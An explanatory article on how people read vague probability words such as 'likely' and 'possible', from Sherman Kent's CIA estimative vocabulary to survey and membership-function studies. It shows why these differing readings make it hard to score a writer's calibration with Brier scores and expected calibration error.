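# Ambiguous probability words and the scoring of calibration in arguments

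## What a calibration score needs and what a hedged sentence leaves out

Probability words are terms such as "likely", "possible" and "almost certain" that state how probable a claim is. They are one kind of hedge, or wording that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. People attach different probabilities to the same word, which makes it hard to check whether a writer hedges appropriately. The standard check is to compare the numerical probabilities a writer stated with how often the claims proved true, but most writers hedge in words.

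The best-known case comes from American intelligence. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, joined the CIA in late 1950 as deputy head of its new Office of National Estimates and led the office's Board from 1952 to 1967, according to the introduction to his collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). The Board produced National Intelligence Estimates, which gave policymakers the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. NIE-29, dated 20 March 1951, considered whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. The Board could not tell what the Kremlin had decided, but NIE-29 said that military and propaganda preparations indicated that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

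A few days later, as Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. Kent wrote that the Board members' failure to communicate with each other shook him more than their failure to communicate with their readers.

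On 4 May, more than a month after that conversation, the agencies issued the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which repeated "serious possibility" and again gave no odds. According to the review, recent developments such as the arrival of jet aircraft and radar in the satellite states gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader could not tell from this whether an attack had become more probable or whether the earlier, unstated odds now rested on better evidence.

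### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to each of eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would have inferred those distinctions from the words. They then started with the numbers and used five steps between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
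|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |
| Impossibility | 0% | |

The table had no row for "possible". Kent wanted to reserve the word for important matters on which the evidence didn't allow any estimate of the odds, so he forbade writers to modify it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests an estimate of the odds. On this table, Kent's own 65% would have counted as "probable", while his colleagues' answers ranged from the bottom edge of "probably not" to well inside "probable".

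The table has no term for probabilities between 12% and 20%. Kent also lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but his note to readers puts "unlikely" at about one chance in four. These problems are small compared with the sixty-point spread among people who had signed the same sentence.

Many colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. Others argued against it, and Kent called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision, and that a writer on speculative matters can hope to convey only a general sense. They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence would not sustain a "probably". Kent answered that "may well" still suggests odds without stating them, which he called fudging. The poets' strongest objection was that a reader who has never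 absorbed the table will miss even a careful writer's meaning. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

Taste and rank also worked against an agreed vocabulary. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) records that R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained that all these odds were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. No drafter would tell the general who chaired the final review that his handwritten revision contained a forbidden word. Kent dropped the idea and went on converting colleagues one at a time.

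### Calibration, discrimination and the two common scores

If the Board had written numbers, a scorer could have kept a record of them. A writer is well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often their claims prove true, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a simple example of ten cases at a confidence of 0.7, of which seven turn out right. Those ten cases are perfectly calibrated as a set, but a single case at 0.7 cannot be, because the error is 0.3 if it turns out right and 0.7 if it turns out wrong.

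A single outcome cannot show that a writer was too confident or not confident enough, unless the writer claimed certainty. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951. That outcome was four times as likely on the estimate of the Board member who thought 20% as on that of the one who thought 80%, but it refutes neither. Only a series of such judgments could show which of them tended to overestimate the danger.

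Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate claims that prove true from those that prove false. A writer can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose a writer gives all ten claims in an argument a probability of 50%, and five prove true. The stated probability matches the frequency, but the reader can't tell which claims are more likely to be true. Now suppose another writer gives five of the same claims 80% and the other five 20%, and four of the first group and one of the second prove true. This writer is just as well calibrated and much more useful to the reader.

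The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A claim given 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if it proves true and 0.49 if it proves false.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score for weather forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the formula above. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who had given the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored 0.42.

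Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they thought, and the squared difference has that property. If a writer believes a claim with probability *p* and states *f*, the score the writer should expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what the writer states, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A writer who believes 70% but states 90% to sound firmer adds 0.04 to their expected loss.

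Expected calibration error leaves discrimination out. The scorer sorts the claims into bins of similar stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{o}_b - \bar{f}_b\right|$$

If a writer gives 90% to ten claims and seven prove true, the calibration error is 0.20. The table below shows both scores for the ten claims described above. It adds a third writer, who sorts the claims as the second did but states each judgment as a certainty.

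| Probabilities stated | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first and second writers have the same expected calibration error. The third writer is overconfident but gets a better Brier score than the first, because the third separates true claims from false ones well enough to outweigh the overstatement.

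Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If a bin holds ten claims stated at 60%, eight of them true, and ten stated at 80%, six of them true, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 70%. The gap is zero, though both groups are 20 points off. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when nearly every claim in a set is true, uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low calibration error. A writer who gives 97% confidence to every claim in a set where 95% are true has an error of only 0.02, but those ratings don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

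The Brier score splits exactly into parts when the scorer groups claims by stated probability. It equals the variance of the outcomes, minus a discrimination term, plus a calibration term. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied this to 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

A forecaster who gave the average frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination reduced that score by about three quarters, and their miscalibration raised it slightly. Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, meaning the analysts separated events from non-events better than their stated probabilities implied.

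### The two inputs

Each of these formulas takes a probability and an outcome. The writer, or someone acting for the writer, must supply the probability. The outcome exists only if the claim is resolvable, meaning that independent judges can later agree on whether it was true.

One of Kent's own examples lacks both a clear probability and an outcome that can be checked. He imagined an analyst writing that Khrushchev "may well have had in the back of his mind" some consideration. "May well" could mean 30% or 70%, and adding a number would not make the sentence scorable, because no later event settles what was in the back of a man's mind. The analyst could instead write, "There is a 60% chance that the minutes, when the archive opens, will show an aide briefing Khrushchev on this subject that week." A scorer can use that sentence, but it makes a narrower claim than the original, which was about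 a motive. Much of what people argue over, including motives, causes and what would have happened otherwise, loses something in the same way when a writer makes it resolvable.

Even a unit that works with numbers sometimes lacks the numeric probability or the clear outcome that a calibration score needs. The analysts Mandel and Barnes studied usually put a number beside the probability word, writing for example that an offensive war within six months was "very unlikely [1/10]". About 20% of the numeric forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. Roughly 16% of forecasts had no number, only a term such as "could" or "might".

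Mandel and Barnes left both groups out of the main analysis and then tested whether the omission mattered. They assumed that readers would take "could" as fifty-fifty, so they entered 0.5 for the forecasts without numbers. The mean Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good. But a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate these forecasts were. The translation, the rule by which a scorer replaces a probability word with a number, fixed their scores in advance. Kent would have refused to enter any number, because under his rule an unmodified "possible" means that the writer has no odds to give.

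### Probability, confidence in the analysis, and politeness

Finding the probability in a hedged sentence is harder because people also use hedges for other purposes. In "We believe it likely that the airfield is military, though the photographs are poor," the word "likely" gives the probability of the claim. The remark about the photographs indicates how far to trust the analysis behind that probability. "We believe" may express only modesty.

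Forecasters can give the same probability to two events while having very different confidence in their analysis. A person about to toss a fair coin gives heads 50% and is fully confident in the reasoning. The same person might also give 50% to the outcome of a vote in a committee they know nothing about. An hour's reading about the committee could move that forecast to 90%, but reading would not change the forecast for the coin. The two 50% forecasts still receive identical Brier scores.

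Professional vocabularies often confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of the claim. Kent quotes the definitions that photo-interpreters, who identified installations from aerial photographs, used to grade their evidence. They called a function "probable" when the evidence for it was strong and other functions looked quite doubtful, and "possible" when it was reasonable and more likely than the others considered. Kent reckoned that their "possible" matched his own "probable", so a scorer who used his table to read their reports would have assigned too low a probability to every level.

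A scorer can also mistake a polite phrase for a change in the odds. Kent noticed that analysts wrote "we believe it likely", though "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75% in his list of synonyms. Multiplying the two gives 56%, which he thought ridiculous. The writers had felt that "it is likely" sounded too sure and had softened it without meaning to change the odds. Kent ruled that "likely" gave the odds and "we believe" didn't change them. If a scorer does multiply, a writer whose "we believe it likely" claims come true 75% of the time will appear underconfident by 19 points.

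A calibration score measures only the stated probability. Weak evidence should already have affected that number, usually by keeping it close to how often such things happen in general, so a scorer who marks the number down again because the writer admits the evidence is weak counts the weakness twice. The admission earns no credit in the score, but it still helps a reader decide whether to act now or wait for better photographs.

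Kent suspected that writers sometimes hedge to escape responsibility, and he listed "serious possibility" with "apparently", "seems" and "reportedly" among the expressions that let them do so while seeming to say something definite. The Board may have used the 1951 sentence to give some odds, to admit that nobody knew what the Kremlin had decided, and to avoid being caught out. Members who were sixty percentage points apart on the odds could still have agreed on the other two aims, which would explain why they all approved the sentence.

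## How differently people read the same probability word

Kent's colleagues on the Board disagreed about one phrase. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed people about 41 expressions. The respondents were 240 analysts from across the US intelligence agencies and 63 policy officers who read their reports in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each expression, they marked the chances out of 100 that it stood for, in steps of ten, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit.

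Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of respondents answering within 10 points of the most common answer. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this threshold. Analysts agreed most on "almost certainly", which 99% of them put within 10 points of 90. For "probably", 90% were within 10 points of 75, and for "likely", 83% were within 10 points of 70. Agreement fell to 55% for "believe", 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility", the phrase in NIE-29. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks, and Wark gave their significant range as 25 to 95.

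Interpretations varied even for the words that passed. Any answer from 60 to 80 counted as agreement on "likely", and about one analyst in six fell outside that range. Policy officers, who read the estimates, also gave consistently lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. The policy officers' most common answers were 80 for "highly likely" and 90 for "undoubtedly", compared with 90 and 100 among analysts.

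### Students, patients and professionals

Psychologists ran similar surveys outside government. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected numbers for 41 words and phrases from 188 men and judged the answers reasonably consistent. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *How Probable Is Probable?*, found large differences between people and heavy overlap between terms. These findings are compatible because the average answer for a word changes little from one group to the next, even though people within each group can differ widely.

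Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the averages that 20 studies had reported for 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly, even though the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts. Mosteller and Youtz thought this made all the words except "possible" suitable for an agreed code.

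A later meta-analysis gives less reason to trust the averages. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people, and calculated an average for each of 35 expressions. For 29 of them, the results differed between studies by far more than chance would explain. Even "impossible" averaged 7% in this analysis, compared with 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's. Nobody can answer below zero, so a few high answers are enough to raise that average.

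*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of how people without medical training read probability words in health information. It included frequency words such as "rare" and "common", which Vogel and colleagues left out. The table gives its figures for eight words, alongside the answers Wark's analysts gave where he asked about the same word or a close equivalent.

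| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer | Wark's analysts: most common answer (share within 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% | 90% (80%), for "highly likely" |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | not reported | 70% (83%) |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% | 75% (90%), for "probably" |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% | not asked |
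| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | not reported | 50% (53%), for "possibly" |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% | 20% (80%) |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13% to 23% | 0% to 90% | not asked |
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% | not asked |

The individual extremes come from only four studies and probably overstate the usual disagreement. Someone who puts "unlikely" at 85% may have misread the question. "Likely" is a more ordinary case. Vogel and colleagues cite answers from 50% to 95% in Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz's survey, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. Those answers range from an even chance to near certainty, yet nobody who gave them has obviously misunderstood the word.

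Readers also keep their own sense of a word when an authority has defined it differently. European Commission guidelines for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "common" for those between 1% and 10%. Andreadis and colleagues found that readers took "rare" to mean 10% and "common" to mean 59% on average, far above both ranges. Kent's "poets" had predicted this when they objected that readers would not have absorbed his table.

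### The two readings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. In one ordinary use, it means only that nothing rules the event out. In that sense, it is possible that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row (a probability of about 0.1%) and also possible that it will land heads at least once in ten tosses (about 99.9%), so the word doesn't indicate how likely an event is.

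"Possible" can also express an estimate. If a doctor says that a complication is possible, the patient may assume that the doctor would have said "likely" if it were likely and would not have mentioned it if the chance were negligible. The patient would then put the probability somewhere between negligible and likely. Readers who interpret the word this way can give a number with some confidence, although they may still disagree about where that range lies.

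On a questionnaire, both groups have to answer on the same scale. People who think "possible" gives no odds must leave the question blank, pick a small number to show that the event isn't ruled out, or pick the middle because every number fits. Kent was one of these people, and Wark mentions that Kent's range for the word was 10 to 90. When respondents marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded the mean, so he would have entered Kent's answer as 50. The peak at 50 for "possibly" may therefore combine analysts who thought the chances were about even with analysts who thought the word gave no odds.

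A scorer who records every "possible" as 50% treats writers who only meant "I can't rule it out" as if they had estimated an even chance.

### Vagueness within one person

If a researcher asks each person for a single number, the answers combine disagreement between people with vagueness in each person's own use of the word. Two readers may understand "likely" differently, but one reader may also think it fits anything from 60% to 85% and mark 70% because the form allows only one answer.

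Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured the vagueness separately in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They described each word by a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the word does not fit it at all) to 1 (the word fits it fully). Participants judged spinners, which are discs with two coloured sectors. If a disc is 70% yellow, a spun pointer has a 70% chance of landing on yellow.

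Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, set out the procedure in detail when they repeated it with 20 graduate students:

1. A computer displays a word such as "likely" above two spinners that show different probabilities, $p_i$ and $p_j$.
2. The participant moves an arrow towards the spinner that the word describes better, and moves it further if the difference in fit is larger. Its position gives a response $R_{ij}$, which is 1 if the word fits only $p_i$ better by the widest margin, 0 if it fits $p_j$ better by the widest margin, and 0.5 if it fits both equally well.
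3. The participant judges every pair. Six spinners make 15 pairs for each word.
4. The researcher converts each response into a difference, $D_{ij} = 2R_{ij} - 1$, and averages the differences for each spinner.
5. The researcher rescales the averages so that none is negative and the best-fitting probability has the value 1.

Suppose a participant compares spinners of 50%, 70% and 90% for the word "likely". The responses are 0.9 in favour of 70% over 50%, 0.7 in favour of 70% over 90%, and 0.8 in favour of 90% over 50%. Subtracting the remainder from each response (0.9 − 0.1 for the first) gives differences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. With each spinner's comparison with itself counted as zero, the average differences are −0.47 for the 50% spinner, 0.40 for 70% and 0.07 for 90%. Rescaling these so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives membership values of 0, 1 and about 0.62. For this participant,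 "likely" fits 70% best and 90% fairly well.

The value of 0.62 is a degree of fit. It does not mean that there is a 62% chance that the participant would use "likely" to mean 90%, and the values for one word need not add up to 1. A scorer who wants a single number can take the probability with the highest membership. Alternatively, as Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, explain, the scorer can weight each probability *p* by its membership value $\mu(p)$:

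$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp}$$

The example has only three spinners, so sums replace the integrals, and the weighted centre is 78%. The best-fitting value was 70%. Two reasonable summaries of one person's understanding of one word therefore differ by eight percentage points, even before accounting for differences between people.

Wallsten and colleagues checked whether participants were moving the arrow arbitrarily by also asking them which of two words better described a single spinner. The curves predicted those judgments well. Rapoport and colleagues tested their participants twice, generally a day or two apart, and found an average correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of values. This suggests that each person's meaning for a word is fairly stable, even though people differ a lot in what they mean by it.

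Even one person can take a probability word to cover a wide range. Wallsten and colleagues asked participants for the lowest and highest probability that each word could represent. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) report in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that the median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible" and over 50 for "possible". Only a few terms, such as "tossup", had a narrow meaning.

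The method affects how vague a word appears. Rapoport and colleagues also had participants directly rate how well a word described one spinner at a time. These ratings produced curves of much the same shape as the paired comparisons did, but in 52 of 100 cases the rating curves were higher, which makes the words look vaguer. The paired comparisons agreed better with a third task, in which participants ranked the spinners, so the direct ratings may have exaggerated the vagueness somewhat.

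Rapoport and colleagues drew 40 curves for "possible", two for each participant. Twenty-two had a single peak, six rose with the probability, three fell, and nine fitted none of these patterns. The spinners for this word ran only from 32% to 77%, so the experiment could not show how well the word fitted a chance of 5%. Rapoport and colleagues considered it meaningless to average such curves across people. Averaging one rising and one falling curve would give a roughly flat curve that describes neither person.

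One person's use of a probability phrase can vary as much as its meaning varies between people. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people chose their own words for 11 spinner probabilities on several occasions. The participants produced 111 different phrases. In about half the cases, the probabilities one person described with a phrase varied more than the phrase's meaning did between people.

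If writers merely disagree about what "likely" means, a scorer can ask each one for a definition and translate accordingly. But if a single writer uses "likely" for anything from 60% to 85%, the definition gives the scorer only a range, and the writer may have had nothing more exact in mind. Getting a single number then requires a further judgment about that particular claim.

### What changes one reader's number

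Wark checked whether his respondents read the words differently on their own and in sentences taken from intelligence documents. For each of the eight expressions he compared, the most common answer in context was within 10 points of the most common answer out of context. He did not consider this conclusive, because he had tried each expression in only one sentence and respondents may have known something about the subject.

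Wark's longer sentences also showed that a reader must decide which event the word applies to. In one, the analysts wrote that North Korea had so far been wary of American power and that they did not expect this to change. Respondents were then asked for the probability that North Korea would continue its provocations against the South. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with three peaks. Wark conceded that the question did not follow from the sentence. Readers face the same difficulty when they try to infer the probability of one claim from a sentence about another, and a precise definition of "expect" would not remove it.

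Experiments that vary one feature of the sentence at a time have found clearer effects of context. One such feature is the event's base rate, or how often events of that kind happen. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions*, had people interpret the same words in forecasts of more and less common events. A reader gives "likely" a higher number when the forecast is for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than when it is for snow there in October.

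This may happen because readers mix in their own beliefs about the weather, or because they think the forecaster uses "likely" relative to what is usual, so that a smaller chance is enough to make October snow "likely". The difference matters to a scorer, who needs the inferred probability, meaning the number the reader thinks the writer meant. A reader who knows that December snow is common may give a high number based mostly on that knowledge rather than on the forecaster's word.

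In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes a more severe medical condition. People told by a doctor that they will possibly go deaf infer a higher chance than people told that they will possibly develop insomnia. Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute this to politeness. Listeners suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, so they raise their estimate to correct for it.

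The pooled figures for side effects show the opposite pattern. Andreadis and colleagues found that readers put a "rare" severe side effect at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%, and a "common" severe one at 43% and a "common" mild one at 50%. The differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap. Readers may also assume a lower base rate for severe side effects, which would lower their estimates. They have less reason to suspect tactful wording in a leaflet than in a conversation with a doctor. A scorer therefore can't apply one fixed correction for severity to every text.

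Negative wording has a more regular effect: people usually place a negative expression further from 50% than its positive counterpart. Lichtenstein and Newman's respondents put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, which add up to 90% rather than the 100% expected if the phrases were mirror images. Reagan and colleagues measured 18 expressions by three methods and found the same general pattern, except in expressions built on "chance".

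Mosteller and Youtz proposed that adding "very" to a probability word halves its distance from the end of the scale, and that negating the word puts it equally close to the opposite end. If "likely" means 72%, it is 28 points from certainty, so the rule puts "very likely" at 86% and "unlikely" at 14%. The averages in the table above are 84% and 18%, so the rule is 2 points too high for "very likely" and 4 points too low for "unlikely". Its estimate for "unlikely" is still closer than 28%, which assumes that "unlikely" is as far from impossibility as "likely" is from certainty.

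Rephrasing a claim in terms of the opposite outcome can change the probability it conveys. On average readings, "The defendant is unlikely to be guilty" means about an 18% chance of guilt, while "The defendant is likely to be innocent" means about a 72% chance of innocence, and so about a 28% chance of guilt. A writer might choose between the two sentences for style, but a scorer using the average readings would record a ten-point difference.

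Probability words also differ in whether they direct attention towards the event or away from it. The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied this by asking people to complete sentences. People who continue "It is possible that she will come, because ..." usually give a reason why she would come. If "possible" is replaced with "doubtful", they usually give a reason why she would not. A word's direction does not depend only on how probable the writer thinks the event is, because "not certain" directs attention away from an event that the writer may think fairly probable.

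In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun told participants about a migraine patient considering a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People took both phrases to mean roughly 30%, but about nine in ten of those who read the positive phrase advised trying the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read the negative one. A scorer who translated both phrases as 30% would have the probability right but miss most of this difference in advice.

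Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010), in *Is Guilt "Likely" or "Not Certain"?*, found that a writer's choice of direction depends on the contrast with a previous probability, so it can reveal something about the writer's earlier opinion. A writer might call an event "likely" if their estimate has risen to 70%, but "not certain" if it has fallen to 70%. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, examined whether the shape of a word's curve predicts its direction, which would connect direction with numerical meaning after all.

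Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which the meanings people gave to numerical probabilities were also imprecise and changed with context. In a third study, people applied both words and numbers to a range of spinners, though the range was smaller for numbers. Writing "70%" reduces the problem, but readers may still interpret the figure differently.

### Stable averages and individual writers

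One objection is that the averages are stable enough to use. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found almost identical median values for 12 expressions among physicians, medical students and other medical professionals. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a systematic review, identifies five levels of probability that both lay people and health professionals interpret reliably, with "likely" or "probable" at 70% and "unlikely" at 20%. If decades of surveys keep finding about 70% for "likely", a scorer could reasonably treat the word as 70%.

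The averages vary for some words and groups. The average for "common" ranged from 34% to 71% between studies. Kong and colleagues compared the averages for seven expressions with those in an earlier study and found the same order but different values. Vogel and colleagues mention a similar result for British, Greek and Malaysian respondents, who ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

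Even a perfectly stable average wouldn't tell a scorer what a particular person meant by a word. The standard error of an average is roughly the standard deviation of the individual answers divided by the square root of the number of people. If individual readings of "likely" had a standard deviation of 12 points, then with 188 respondents, as in Lichtenstein and Newman's survey, the average would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. But if the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the respondents would be more than 12 points from that average. Surveying more people would make the average more precise without bringing individual readings closer together.

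The 2024 review lists "possible" as a reliable term, at 40% with a range of 30% to 60%, because its interpretation was consistent across studies. But studies can agree on an average even when readers disagree. If half of all readers took the word to mean 20% and half took it to mean 60%, every large survey would find an average close to 40%, even though no reader would take it to mean 40%.

The survey average is more useful for assessing a large group of writers than for judging any one of them. If the writers use "likely" as the survey respondents did, those who mean more than 72% and those who mean less will roughly balance out in the group's average forecast. But if one person wrote the whole argument and always means 85% by "likely", the survey average will be 13 points too low every time, and scoring more of that person's claims will not correct the error.

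Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal Comparison of Subjective Probabilities*, found that rank is a better basis for translating one person's words. Their participants used extremely different vocabularies, but when each person's words were listed by strength, words with the same rank had similar meanings. One person's second-strongest term could stand for much the same probability as another's, even if the words were different. To use this, a scorer needs the writer's full ranked list, which an article that contains "likely" twice and "possible" once does not supply.

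## Why the spread makes an argument's hedging hard to judge

Suppose a writer marks 20 claims "likely" and 13 of them, or 65%, prove true. To judge whether "likely" was the right hedge, a scorer must first put a number on it. The average reading in the health studies was 72%, but 60% and 85% are ordinary readings too. The writer's calibration score depends on which reading the scorer picks.

| Translation of "likely" | Calibration part | Part the translation cannot change | Brier score | The writer looks |
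|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.230 | slightly underconfident |
| 72% | 0.0049 | 0.2275 | 0.232 | somewhat overconfident |
| 85% | 0.0400 | 0.2275 | 0.268 | badly overconfident |

The calibration part is the squared gap between the number assigned to the word and the observed frequency, so for 60% it is (0.60 − 0.65)². Because this writer used the same word for every claim, the other part, 0.65 × 0.35, depends only on the outcomes. A writer who used several words could lower it by discriminating well between true and false claims.

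A scorer who reads "likely" as 60% would tell the writer to be a little bolder, while one who reads it as 72% would recommend more caution, even though the Brier scores for the two readings differ by only 0.002.

A single claim is much weaker evidence. If a "likely" claim proves true, it scores 0.16 when "likely" is read as 60%, 0.08 at 72% and 0.02 at 85%. If it proves false, it scores 0.36, 0.52 and 0.72. Lower scores are better, so the 85% reading scores best if the claim is true and worst if it is false, whatever the writer meant. A claim is only about 1.4 times as likely to prove true if its real probability is 85% as if it is 60%, so one outcome is far too little evidence to show that anyone hedged badly.

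### Choosing the numbers after the outcomes

A scorer who has already seen the outcomes can set "likely" to 65%, which makes the calibration part exactly zero. The same trick works for a whole vocabulary. If the writer uses word *w* for $n_w$ of *N* claims, a share $o_w$ of those claims prove true, and the scorer translates the word as $t_w$, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_w n_w (t_w - o_w)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_w n_w\, o_w(1 - o_w)$$

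The translation appears only in the first sum, and setting each $t_w$ equal to $o_w$ removes it. Even a writer whose "almost certain" claims come true 30% of the time then looks perfectly calibrated, because the scorer has taken this writer's "almost certain" to mean 30%. This is an identification problem, because the outcomes alone cannot show whether a writer misjudged the odds or judged them well and used words oddly. If the scorer may choose the numbers after seeing the outcomes, calibration cannot be tested, and the score can measure only how well the words separate true claims from false ones.

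Weather forecasts show how much this freedom can change a score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compared four methods of forecasting rain at Niamey in Niger. The European weather centre's forecasts had the worst Brier score, 0.266, and a purely statistical method had the best, 0.206. Dimitriadis and colleagues then replaced the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, never assigning a lower frequency to a higher stated probability. This cut the European centre's score to 0.200. If only the centre's forecasts had been adjusted, they would have moved from last place to first.

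Hedging is even harder to judge when a writer uses many different phrases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which no two predictions share a value, so the observed frequency for each prediction is just its own outcome, 0 or 1. Similarly, if a writer never repeats a phrase, a scorer who fits a probability to each phrase separately will get a perfect Brier score of zero, and even the apparent discrimination will be meaningless.

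A number fitted to outcomes may no longer be what the writer meant. There are still good reasons to fit one, and Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) do so in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* to predict when a language model's answers are wrong. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts' forecasts became better calibrated when they moved most of the probabilities towards 0 or 100%, with the calibration term falling from 0.016 to 0.0021. This adjustment changed 90% to 100%. In one forecast they quote, 90% was the number beside "almost certain", so the adjustment treats something the analyst called almost certain as certain.

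Mandel and Barnes warned against fitting such corrections to small sets of forecasts or carrying them over to another organization. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the same kind of fit on a machine-learning system. It treats the fit as a description of the results and notes that the fit can look too good in small samples.

A scorer can avoid the problem by fixing the translation of words into numbers before the outcomes are known, or by fitting it to one batch of claims and testing it on the next. If "likely" claims come true 65% of the time in the first batch and 64% in the second, the writer is at least consistent, and a regular reader could learn to take the word as 65%. A new reader who takes it as 85% would still be misled. Whether that is the writer's fault depends on what the word means to the intended readers, which a scorer can't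 determine from any record of outcomes.

People may also unknowingly change their memory of what they meant by a probability word to fit what happened. A vague word leaves more room for this than a number does. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspected that analysts who wrote that something "may occur" later remember having meant more than 50% if it happened and less than 50% if it did not. They did not test this, but they cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts' memories of their own probabilities drifted 10 to 15 points towards what had happened.

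### What a scorer can test without a translation

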